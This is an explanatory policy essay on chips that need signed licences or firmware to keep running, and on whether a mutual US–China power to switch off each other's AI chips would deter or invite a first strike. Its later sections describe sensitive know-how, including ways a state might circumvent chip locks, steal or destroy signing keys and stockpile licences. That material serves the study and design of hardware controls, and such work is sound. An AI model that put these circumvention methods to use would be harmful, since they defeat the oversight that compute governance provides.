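# If the United States and China could each switch off the other's AI chips: deterrent or incentive to strike first

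## What governed AI chips are and what makes deterrence stable

If the United States and China could each stop the other's AI chips, that power might restrain them both, or it might tempt one of them to use it first. The possibility arises from proposals to control advanced AI through the hardware it runs on. Under these proposals, a chip would check whether it had permission to work and would stop once the permission ran out. Most of the proposals are meant to help a government enforce its export rules, or several governments enforce a treaty. But a permission that a foreign authority can refuse to renew is also a threat. Strategists have studied mutual threats between rival states since the 1950s in the case of nuclear weapons.

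*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, and three include licences built into chip firmware. None of the proposals has been implemented.

### Keys, signatures and licences

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example, and a frontier developer may use more than 100,000 of them. Like most complex chips, AI chips depend on firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware and controls its basic functions before any user's program runs. Anyone who can replace the firmware can change what the chip does, so manufacturers protect it with digital signatures.

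A digital signature relies on a pair of matching numbers, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. The signer uses the secret number to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone can use the public number to check that the signer approved that exact message, but not to produce a new signature. An authority's signing key is the secret number it uses to approve licences or firmware updates. If the manufacturer permanently builds the matching public number into the chip, the chip can reject any licence or update that the holder of the signing key has not approved.

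Chips may also hold secrets of their own, separate from the authority's. According to Edgeless Systems' *nvidia hopper h100*, every H100 contains a unique private key, burned into its fuses at production, for which Nvidia issues a certificate. The chip uses this key to sign a statement of which firmware it is running. An outsider can use that statement to identify the chip and check its firmware, but not to control it. Control comes from the authority's signing key, because a governed chip will not run without a signature made with that key.

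A governed chip is an AI accelerator with a built-in mechanism that checks rules or permissions and can restrict the chip's use. The permission may be a signed licence that the chip needs to keep working and that expires after a set time or amount of use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this scheme offline licensing. It is "offline" because the chip needs no live connection to the authority; the operator can carry the licence into the data centre as a file.

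Suppose that a data centre in one country runs a governed chip and an authority in another country issues the licences. A typical cycle would go like this:

1. Some time before the current licence expires, the chip generates a request containing its identity and a fresh random number. The operator forwards the request.
2. The authority decides whether to approve. If it does, it writes a licence that names the chip, repeats the random number and sets a limit, say ninety days or a certain quantity of computation. It signs the licence with its signing key.
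3. The operator loads the file. The chip checks the signature against the public number in its hardware, then checks that the identity and the random number match, which rules out a licence copied from another chip or saved from an earlier year.
4. The chip sets its internal meter to the new limit and carries on computing while the meter runs down. Before it reaches zero the chip generates another request, with another random number.

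The meter has to be trustworthy, because an owner who could turn back the chip's clock or hide some of its work from the count would have a licence that never ended. O'Gara and colleagues therefore include secure clocks, counters and meters among the components they examine, along with protection against physical tampering.

Users notice nothing while the authority signs every request, but if it stops signing, the meter runs out and the chip stops without receiving an order. A party with disable power, the ability to stop another party's governed chips, can therefore use it either by sending a command or by refusing to sign. A refusal is harder to date than a command and easier to mistake for a late file or an administrative error.

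*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result with a different design, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned them to study. The design puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor would have to install a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, or it would block the chip. The firmware's approval expires at the end of each interval. The interval is programmable, so whoever sets it also decides how soon refusing a new approval would block the chip.

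### Seeing, setting rules and stopping

Public debate about "kill switches" tends to conflate several powers that a state could hold separately: seeing where a chip is or what it computes, setting the rules the chip enforces, and stopping the chip altogether. The power to stop chips is the one that lets a state hold its rival's chips hostage.

Location checks can show where a chip is but can't switch it off. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes software that measures how long a signal takes to travel to and from a chip, which locates the chip to within about 50 miles. The software collects no information about the models or data on the chip, and a chip found in the wrong country keeps computing as before. The Action Fund campaigns for these checks, so it has reason to emphasize how little they do, but these limits follow from how the method works.

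The design by Petrie and colleagues lets a chip's owner use the guarantee processor to prove facts about the chip's work to others, with or without also enforcing rules. For example, the firmware might require that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing also has particular safety features. The right to write such rules could belong to the owner alone or to a quorum of states, meaning an agreed minimum number of them.

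O'Gara and colleagues sort mechanisms into those that give outsiders visibility and those that enable enforcement. This division is sensible for a regulator but too coarse for studying deterrence, because enforcement covers both setting rules for chips and stopping them. Two states could agree on a rule against very large training runs and have every chip apply it automatically, without either state being able to interrupt the other's permitted work. An authority that only renews licences might write no rules but still be able to halt a country's data centres.

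In practice, one power over a chip can lead to another. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could allow someone to deactivate smuggled chips. The holder of the firmware signing key can also add a licence check to a chip that had none by approving new firmware, as long as the chip's owner installs it. The owner has little choice if the chip stops working without regular updates.

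A governed chip can be stopped without being destroyed. A chip that has merely missed an update is intact and would presumably start again once it received one, so a state that refuses to sign an update can change its mind later, unlike a state that has launched a missile. Petrie and colleagues do allow for an optional response to tampering in which the chip permanently disables itself by blowing many of its own microscopic fuses, but they keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

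### Hostages, retaliation and the temptation to go first

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by threatening harm that would outweigh its gains. The adversary must believe that the other side can and would carry out the threat. When two sides hold mutual hostages, each can respond to an attack by harming something the other values. Medieval rulers exchanged relatives for this purpose. In the Cold War the hostages were cities, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit their missile defences, which kept the cities exposed.

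Holding a hostage protects a state only if the state can still harm the hostage after being attacked. Strategists call this ability assured retaliation or, in the nuclear case, a second-strike capability. In a hypothetical example, two states each have 100 nuclear bombers, parked ten to an airfield, and one bomber can destroy an airfield and everything on it. The state that attacks first can send ten bombers and destroy all 100 of its rival's. Even if none of the ten returns, it has 90 left and its rival has none. Both governments can work this out, so the danger exists even if neither wants a war. A government that believes the other is about to launch must choose between striking first, which leaves it with 90 bombers, and waiting, which leaves it with none.

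If the same 100 weapons were on submarines that the other side could not find, a surprise attack would destroy none of them, and the victim could answer with all 100. The weapons would be just as numerous and destructive, but striking first would no longer reduce the retaliation, and the victim could wait without losing its ability to reply. Weapons that an enemy can destroy before use give the enemy a reason to attack and their owner a reason to use them early, and making the weapons able to survive an attack removes both reasons.

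The first-strike advantage is how much better off a state is if it strikes first than if the other side does. It equals F − S, where F is the value of the outcome after striking first and S is the value after being struck. It is very large with the parked bombers and close to zero with the submarines. Because it compares two bad outcomes, even a large advantage need not make a state attack when both sides expect peace and prefer it even to a successful strike. The advantage begins to matter when one side doubts that peace will last. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that the other may.

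A state strikes pre-emptively when it believes an attack is imminent, and preventively when it expects to become weaker later. Petrie and colleagues worry about something close to a preventive strike. They describe a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, one state gains a massive technological lead, and its rivals take military action before the lead becomes decisive. They propose, among other remedies, chips that would need several states' approval for steps such as large new training runs. However, they write only a few lines on strategic stability and do not work out what the approving states might do to each other in a crisis.

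They argue that automatic rules on chips could work where conventional deterrence fails, for instance against terrorists who are indifferent to punishment. That is right as far as it goes, but such a rule works by enforcement. It makes the forbidden act impossible, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone. A threat to stop renewing licences is deterrence. It leaves the act possible and threatens a penalty for it, so it depends on what the other side values and believes, just as nuclear threats do.

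A bomber on a runway is both a weapon and a target, so destroying it also removes a means of reply. A state whose AI chips were switched off would still have its means of reply, a signing key. Judged on this point alone, a mutual power to disable chips looks closer to the submarines. The resemblance fails if the attacker has by then found a way to run its own chips without the victim's signature, or if the victim needed the lost computing power for its defence.

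### Where things stood in December 2026

The United States and China had no publicly known arrangement of this kind in December 2026. The AI-incident channel they agreed on in September gives neither country control over the other's chips.

The Chip Security Act was the closest thing to a legal basis on the American side, but it was not yet law. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a page that tracks the House bill, lists its introduction in May 2025 and a 42–0 vote on 26 March 2026 to report it to the full House. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the measure by November. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the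 final package. Congress still had to pass that package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Act is about monitoring exported chips. As proposed in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), it would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, and on-site audits, attestations by a trusted company or location pings would all qualify. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so the Act could not give China any matching power over American data centres.

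Huizenga's wording does not necessarily prohibit a kill switch, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" one. The bill provides that nothing in the section directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip outside a permitted area). The department might still be able to require one on its own initiative, and the same clause leaves its other enforcement powers under export-control law untouched. Eastland's sources said that the bill went into the final package with minimal changes.

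Nvidia moved in the same direction on its own. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its technology for tracking where chips are. Tracking is also a way to monitor chips rather than disable them.

Whoever signs a chip's firmware comes closest to being able to stop it today. For Nvidia's accelerators, that is Nvidia. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how a small security processor on the Hopper and Blackwell generations starts from read-only memory and runs the next piece of firmware only after checking its signature. That piece then verifies and loads the main firmware. For Huawei's Ascend, the leading Chinese accelerator line, the public evidence is indirect because it concerns Kunpeng,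 Huawei's general-purpose server processor. Huawei states that its Kunpeng servers start only with officially released, signed software, and Huawei's *Hardware RoT* adds that the root public key is stored in fuses inside the processor. Huawei very likely signs Ascend's firmware too, but that is an inference.

A firmware signature by itself gives little power to disable a chip. Under the instructions in Huawei Cloud's *Upgrading the Ascend NPU Firmware*, the server's own administrator uploads, checks and runs the package. An owner who distrusts an update can decline to install it, and nothing in that procedure makes the chip stop working if its firmware is out of date. Sharma (2026) warns in the opinion column *'Kill switch'* of hidden switches in the next batches of chips, but concedes that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled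 customers' chips over export controls.

The two countries would also start from unequal positions. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, about one in eighteen. Some of China's chips are American designs. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* puts Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China at 2.4 billion dollars in a single quarter of 2026, after which the company stopped shipping them. Chinese companies have no comparable trade selling accelerators to American data centres. If Washington ordered Nvidia to use its signing key to switch off Chinese customers' chips, Beijing would have almost no Chinese-signed chips in America to switch off in return.

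## How one state could switch off another's chips, and how fast

If Washington ordered Nvidia to switch off its Chinese customers' chips, the company would need a way to do it, such as sending the chips a command, getting their owners to install restrictive firmware, or refusing to renew licences that the chips need. An owner can block a command by disconnecting the data centre from the network, but the chips would still stop working when their licences expired.

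### Sending a command

Most people picture a kill switch as a command. The attacker sends a signed message over the network, the chip checks the signature, and the chip stops within moments. This works only if the chip already contains firmware or circuits that respond to the message, the attacker holds the right signing key, and the message reaches the chip.

The owner can stop a shutdown command from reaching the chips, but only by acting before it arrives. A data centre that trains models can work without any outside connection, and some operators isolate ("air-gap") their sites for security. A cloud company would lose its customers if it disconnected, but it can filter what reaches the chips. If a command only halts a chip, a second command can restart it, but a chip that has blown its internal fuses can't recover.

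Nvidia wrote in August 2025, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. It was answering an accusation from Beijing. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the Cyberspace Administration of China had demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for Chinese data centres to comply with American export controls. Neither the denial nor the accusation is strong evidence, because Nvidia would lose sales if customers believed the accusation, and Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

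Nvidia has a live connection to many of its customers' chips through Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that it now requires certain foreign cloud providers to run. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one frontier developer may use. Fleet Intelligence sends information out of the data centre. Converge Digest reports that it is read-only, so it doesn't change the settings of the machines it runs on, and that customers can inspect its published source code. Nvidia could presumably add a stop command in a later version, but a customer who read the code would see the command and could remove the program.

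A hidden command inside the chip would be much harder to find. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe one arrangement for two rival blocs that don't trust each other's hardware. Every chip carries two security processors, one from each bloc, and locks down if their outputs differ. They argue that each processor would then block backdoors in the other. This would work against a backdoor that lets forbidden work through, but either bloc could still shut the chip down by having its own processor produce a wrong output.

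### Installing restrictive firmware

New firmware can restrict a chip without stopping it, for example by slowing it or keeping it out of large clusters. Aarne and Petrie mention rules that throttle one type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. A coalition could use such a rule to hurt that state, even though the rule formally applied to everyone.

The attacker needs the firmware signing key, or enough power over the manufacturer to make it sign, and the owner must then install the signed firmware. The owner can usually decline, as the administrator of a Huawei Ascend server can today. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore consider voluntary updates insufficient if chips have to comply with new rules. They suggest combining firmware updates with licences that specify a minimum firmware version. A chip running an older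 version would stop working.

Suppose a data centre runs version 11 on three-month licences when the authority releases a restrictive version 12. The operator can ignore version 12 until the current licences run out, but the next ones will require it. Isolating the site doesn't help, because the operator still needs licences from outside.

An owner who gives in and installs a restrictive update can't go back to the earlier firmware if the update raises the lowest version number that the chip will accept. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, explains this usual protection against rollback. The chip stores the number, which can only rise. Manufacturers use this protection to keep attackers from reloading old firmware with known flaws. The restrictive update doesn't damage the chip, and the holder of the signing key can lift the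 restriction at any time by signing a newer version.

Someone also has to write and test the firmware. Petrie roughly estimates that adding a licence check to existing chips would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. A state that wanted to use restrictive firmware in a crisis would have to prepare it well in advance.

### Refusing to renew a licence

A licence in Petrie's firmware design needs only the identity of one chip, a serial number that the chip records so that nobody can use the licence twice, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

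To stop the chip, the authority withholds the next licence file. It doesn't need access to the data centre or its network, or to know where the chip is. But the chip must require that authority's signature; if it would accept another state's signature instead, one state's refusal has no effect. Because each licence names a chip, the authority can cut off a single company's chips and keep renewing everyone else's licences.

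Disconnecting a chip from the network doesn't help its owner if the authority refuses to issue new licences, because the chip stops working without them. An owner who expects a refusal could stockpile licences. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the authority issue more only after the chip provides signed proof that it has used its earlier ones. The authority can then limit the size of the owner's reserve.

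Some location checks would work the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes firmware that deactivates or limits a chip that moves to an unauthorised area. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip that locks down unless it can verify that it is close enough to an authorised "landmark" server. They see an advantage in this design because the server's owner could restrict places but not single out individual devices. That would hardly matter to a country whose chips all depended on foreign landmarks, because whoever ran the servers could shut down all the chips, and any chip that lost its connection would lock down too.

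A chip whose licence has lapsed works again once the authority signs a new licence, unless the authority has lost every copy of its signing key. The computing time lost in between can't be recovered. If the chips blow their own fuses when they detect tampering, a country trying to get around the lock might also permanently destroy some of its own chips.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

A firmware lock checks the licence in one place, which someone with the chip on a laboratory bench may be able to attack. Software can't fix this weakness. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes putting the check in thousands of "security blocks", small circuits that each control some simple but essential part of the chip's work. For example, a block might control a switch that sends data left or right depending on one digit of its address. If the block shuts the switch,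 the data goes nowhere and the computation fails.

Every block keeps its own usage allowance and works independently of the others:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero, so the block's part of the chip doesn't work yet.
2. The block generates a random challenge, a 128-bit number known as a nonce, and the chip passes it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
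4. The block checks the signature against a public number that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by the specified amount.
5. Each operation that the block lets through reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block halts the logic it controls until another licence arrives.

A 128-bit number is so long that a block would practically never generate the same one twice, so old licences are useless.

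The blocks take up little room. The largest part of each is the signature checker, which needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each. Petrie rounds the whole block to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

Petrie calls his scheme a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go of it. He doesn't use an "off" signal because nobody can reliably send one to chips that are in unknown places, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. Smugglers would keep their chips in these conditions, and so might a government that feared a shut-off. With a dead man's switch, the authority doesn't have to find the chips, because hiding them also cuts them off from new licences.

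The large number of blocks is meant to make tampering harder. Attackers in computer security usually need only one success, but here they have to defeat thousands of circuits on each chip without damaging the logic beside them. A brief voltage disturbance might make one block skip its check but is unlikely to make thousands skip it at once. Editing the circuits with an ion beam would take thousands of precise cuts per chip, and most such tools can't resolve features as small as those on the most advanced chips.

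Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, in case someone breaks the signature method. One kind uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must include 50 of them, which the block picks at random each time. Even if an eavesdropper knew half of the secret after five years of roughly monthly licences, forging a licence for one block would still take about 2^25 guesses, or a year at one guess a second.

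The design has no prototype or test results. Petrie worries mainly about a well-funded group without state backing, such as a secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He treats a government that openly tries to unlock chips it holds as a more ambitious case. Between the United States and China that would be the ordinary case, and he does not show that the design would withstand it. Such a government might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography, and it might have helped design or make the chips.

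His remedy for a backdoor inserted in the factory is to audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips. According to Aarne and Petrie, inspectors who examine one device in a thousand have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a compromised batch of a thousand. Sampling helps against a bad batch if the inspectors recognise the backdoor, but not against a flaw hidden in the approved design, which every chip would share.

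Flaws could also stop chips that have valid licences. Petrie expects ordinary design checks to catch these flaws. A government whose economy ran on the chips would want stronger assurance, because it couldn't tell from the effect whether a shutdown was accidental or deliberate.

No one could add the security blocks to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build security hardware into all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for frontier development. On that estimate, the blocks would take about four to eight years to cover the chips used for frontier development. The firmware version could come sooner but would be easier for a state to break.

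### How licence length sets the speed

A refusal takes effect gradually, as the licences already in the chips run out. A simple calculation illustrates the pace, using figures that don't come from any of the proposals.

Suppose that every licence lasts L days and that the owner renewed different chips on different days, so that the expiry dates are evenly spread. On the day the authority stops signing, some chips have almost L days left, some have almost none, and the rest are evenly distributed in between. After t days, the chips that had less than t days left have stopped, and they make up t/L of the total. The share still running is therefore

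share running = 1 − t/L, for t up to L.

After a week, 77% of chips with 30-day licences are still running (1 − 7/30), as are 92% of those with 90-day licences. The table also covers other cases, including firmware that expires on all chips on the same date.

| Days since the last renewal | 2-day licences | 30-day licences | 90-day licences | Firmware expiring everywhere on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
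| 1 | 50% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The owner loses less computing in the first week than these shares suggest, because some chips stop later in the week than others. The loss is about 12% of that week's computing with 30-day licences and about 4% with 90-day licences. A shut-off on these terms is more like a tightening blockade than a missile strike, and it gives diplomats time to negotiate.

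Petrie's embedded design could shut chips down much faster. In one calculation he assumes that each block receives two licences a day, and he suggests that licences last long enough, perhaps a few days, for an operator to repair a broken connection. If the authority refused to renew two-day licences, half of a country's chips would stop within a day and all of them within two. Longer licences would slow the attack, but also the authority's response to a real emergency.

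The authority can shorten the delay by planning ahead. It decides how much use each licence allows, so it could issue one-week licences instead of the usual three-month ones for a while before it stops renewing them. The owner would notice the change but might mistake it for a new security policy.

If a firmware update's approval ends on a fixed calendar date, all the chips keep running until that date and then stop together unless they receive a new update. Expiries are spread out, as they are with licences, if approval instead lasts three months from the day of installation.

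The timing of the refusal then matters more than the length of the interval. If a state withholds its signature the day after an update, it starts a crisis nearly three months before the chips stop. If it waits until the last day, it can stop them all within hours. Its own chips would stop too if they ran the same firmware, unless it had found a way around the lock. But both sides know the deadline in advance and can start asking about a missing signature weeks before it.

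### Restarts, rationing and broken training runs

The formula assumes that every chip runs to the end of its licence. In Petrie's embedded design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it is powered off and needs fresh approval to restart. A chip in his firmware design also loses the unused part of its licence at power-off, but an owner with a spare licence could load that.

The real decline would be steeper than licence expiry alone would cause, because data centres power chips down for repairs and lose others to faults. If 1% of the remaining chips lost power each day and could not get approval to restart, 86% of chips would still be running after a week with 90-day licences, rather than 92%. With 30-day licences, the share would be 71% rather than 77%. A blackout without backup power would stop an entire site at once, however long its licences had left.

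An owner might be able to stretch the remaining allowance if the licence counts clock cycles or operations rather than days, because it may then hardly run down while the chip sits idle. Petrie and Aarne mention the risk that an operator secretly saves up usage this way, and suggest usage reports as a remedy. A country whose chips were being shut off could save up usage openly. For example, it might keep half of its chips idle but switched on, and use them for its most urgent work after the others had stopped.

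Switching off even a small share of chips would disrupt large training runs. Such a run splits each step among thousands of chips, which must exchange results before any of them can begin the next. When a chip drops out, the job usually halts, and the operator restarts it from a saved copy with a spare chip or a smaller cluster. In a cluster of 10,000 chips with 90-day licences and evenly spread expiry dates, a licence would expire about every 13 minutes, or 111 times a day. Unless the operator found a way to limit these interruptions, the run might make almost no progress in the first week, even though more than nine-tenths of the chips still worked.

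The owner can plan around expiry dates because, unlike ordinary faults, they are predictable. On the day renewals stop, half of the chips with 90-day licences have at least 45 days left. If the owner can regroup these chips without switching them off, the training run can continue at about half its former speed for six weeks. Meanwhile, the chips with less time left can answer users' requests. Each request needs far fewer chips than training does, so each expiry reduces the number of requests the country can handle but doesn't stop the service.

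## Whether a state whose chips are switched off can still retaliate

A state that switches off its rival's chips leaves intact the signing key that the rival would use to retaliate. If each country could switch off the other's chips by withholding licences, and Washington stopped renewing licences for chips in China, Beijing could still refuse to renew them for chips in America. A nuclear attacker, by contrast, aims first at the missiles and bombers that its victim would use to retaliate.

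### Keys as weapons, chips as hostages

In the simplest case, two states have equal computing power, every chip in each country needs licences from the other, and neither state can bypass this requirement. A state whose chips are switched off can then retaliate by turning off the servers that license the other's chips. It doesn't need AI chips to do this, because ordinary servers can issue the licences. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, many small circuits on each chip need licences of their own. One of his calculations has a million chips with a thousand circuits each, and every circuit receives two licences a day. That requires two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, which a modest number of ordinary servers could produce.

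To retaliate, a government would have to order its licensing authority to stop issuing licences for the attacker's chips. Because of the number of licences involved, the servers would sign them automatically, so if an attack cut the government off from the authority, the servers might keep issuing the attacker's licences.

The attacker also gets a head start. If both sides use 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and the victim takes two days to respond, the attacker's chips shut off at the same rate as the victim's, but two days later. This keeps the attacker ahead by 2/30, or about 7%, of its original computing power. With 2-day licences, the same delay would leave the attacker with all its chips when the victim lost its last one.

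The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a balance of terror is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. He considered a weapon defensive if it could hurt people but couldn't damage the other side's striking force. A signing key comes close to that description in the simplest case.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no such second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field. A mutual shut-off might supply one. The paper also gives a formula for the nuclear case that shows how much depends on the reliability of the reply. A first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize exceeds

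V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the probability that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage that retaliation would do, and I is a cost that the attacker pays either way. Take D = 100 and I = 5 as an illustration. If the attacker has a 10% chance of escaping retaliation, the prize must be worth 950. At 50% it need only be worth 110, and at 90% about 17. For chips, π is the probability that the victim's refusal to sign has no effect on the attacker.

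### An attacker that has unlocked its own chips

The attacker can escape retaliation most completely through circumvention, which means getting its own governed chips to run without the required approval. Aarne and Petrie describe how this could happen under a shared system. In their basic arrangement, a small group of major states, the approvers, must all sign each firmware update, and chips lock down if they don't receive a new update in time. An approver that refuses to sign stops its own chips along with everyone else's. But an approver that had secretly found a way around the mechanism could refuse to sign and lock down the others' chips while its own kept running.

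The victims would still have their keys, but the attacker's chips would no longer depend on those keys. Aarne and Petrie also consider a milder version, in which the state with unlocked chips uses its veto to keep the existing rules in force for everyone else. They conclude that even the possibility of falling so far behind could make these agreements unacceptable to many important states. They suggest letting some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the old firmware, so that a single refusal would not stop the chips.

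How easily a rival could detect circumvention depends on the method. If technicians have to tamper with each chip by hand, a state can free its chips only gradually, which gives inspectors time to notice. Aarne and Petrie suggest random inspections, cameras, and logs of when each chip was powered off. Exploiting a firmware flaw would be harder to detect, because a state could test the exploit on a few chips and then use it on all of them on the day of the attack. Until then, the state would presumably keep requesting licences it no longer needed, so its rival would see nothing unusual.

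Rivals would also have reason to distrust each other's advice about the design. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how a state with a decisive advantage might reassure others, notes that each side has an incentive to advocate conditions it privately knows it can cheat. One of its examples is a kill switch that would automatically cut power to a country's crucial military data centres if that country struck first. The paper acknowledges that a very advanced state could circumvent this punishment, and that a false alarm could be disastrous.

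Both countries would probably try to break the locks on their own chips, if only to learn whether the other could. Schelling saw the same problem in the search for ways to detect missile submarines. The United States had to look for a method because the Soviet Union might find one, but it had reason to hope none existed, since both sides were safer if the submarines stayed hidden. Unlike the navy in Schelling's example, a government that found a flaw in its chips' locks could either report it and have it repaired for everyone, or keep quiet and become immune to retaliation.

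Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when a state would break an agreement. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, p the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the side that defects first wins if there is no catastrophe. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

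W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With W = 1.5 and p = 10%, the agreement holds if q is below 74%. They think fast detection could keep q below this level when the agreement relies on verification and leaves both sides free to respond. They expect q to be higher when the chips enforce the rules, because the other side needs time to free its chips.

The model does not let either side switch off the other's chips. If the defector could also stop its rival's computing, q might approach 100%, and the inequality would then hold only if p, the risk of catastrophe, were above one-third. Few governments are likely to put the risk that high, so on these values a state that had both powers would be tempted to use them. The result is sensitive to W, however. A state that valued winning at only 1.1 times cooperation and put the risk at 10% would stay in the agreement even if q were close to 100%.

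### Stealing a key and destroying one

The attacker might instead target the victim's key. Petrie lists three attacks on the systems outside the chips: deleting the authority's keys, stealing them, and cutting the connection between the authority and the chips. All three are security failures for a regulator, but they have very different effects for a state planning a shut-off, and only theft disarms the victim.

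Suppose that American chips need licences signed with a Chinese key, and the United States destroys every copy of that key. The chips would stop as their current licences ran out. They would never work again, because in Petrie's design the manufacturer wires the matching public number into the circuits, so the chips can't accept a replacement key. The United States would have brought China's retaliation on itself, and China could no longer reverse it as part of a settlement. Cutting the connection that delivers the licences would have a similar but temporary effect. The United States might delay the shutdown by stockpiling licences beforehand.

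This protection works only if the chips need regular permission to keep running. If they instead run until they receive a stop command, an attacker can prevent retaliation by destroying the victim's key or blocking its messages.

An attacker that steals a copy of the signing key can sign its own licences for as long as its chips last. The victim still has the original and may not realise that withholding licences would no longer disable those chips. It couldn't switch to a new key, because the public numbers the chips use to check signatures are permanent. Even if a firmware update could change them, the attacker would have to install it.

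Petrie suggests several remedies for theft:

- The authority can keep its keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages internally and are built not to release the key.
- It can require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can sign.
- It can use different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who gets one key frees only one batch.

The security modules are not enough by themselves, because an intruder who could not extract the key might still get a module to sign licences with very large allowances, if the design permits them. Petrie's proposal to mix several kinds of circuit on each chip would help, although he makes it for other reasons. Some circuits would check a signature and others would check a secret shared in advance with the authority, so a thief would need both the signing key and the authority's records.

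Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several distant places to guard against deletion. Backups protect the country whose chips need the licences, but they also give a thief more places to look. If a spy agency had a 2% chance of copying the key from any one site, ten independent sites would raise the chance of at least one success to about 18%. The key's owner would want few copies if it thought only of its deterrent, but its rival would want many, because an accident at the only vault could ruin all the rival's chips.

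Extra missiles leave a country with more to retaliate with after a first strike, whereas extra copies of a key for switching off chips add nothing to its retaliation and make theft more likely. In Schelling's example, a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter it, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200. The attacker needs more than 800 against 400 missiles, and more than 2,400 against 800. A treaty that cut both sides to a small number of missiles could therefore make a surprise attack easier.

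### How much of each side's computing the other can stop

Even if a state's signing key is perfectly secure, the state can't use it to stop chips that don't need a signature from that key. A state's hostage share is the fraction of its usable AI computing power that its rival can stop. For example, if states A and B each have 100 units of computing power, and B can stop 40 of A's units while A can stop 90 of B's, then A's hostage share is 40% and B's is 90%.

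| | A's computing power | B's computing power | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shut-off | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 |
| Only A refuses to renew | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Only B refuses to renew | 60 | 100 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Both refuse | 60 | 10 | 6 to 1 |

B can retaliate in full, and A loses 40 units when it does. Whether that deters A depends on what A wants the computing for. If A wants it mainly to run its economy, it has lost two-fifths of its computing and gained nothing. If A is racing B to develop more powerful AI, it has gone from parity to a sixfold lead and may consider the loss acceptable. The ratio of A's computing to B's rises sixfold whatever the starting sizes, because A keeps 60% of its computing and B keeps 10%.

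The last row is the same whichever state moves first, so unequal hostage shares can tempt A to start a shut-off, but they don't make it urgent for A to start before B does. The urgency arises when replies are slow or when a state can escape the reply.

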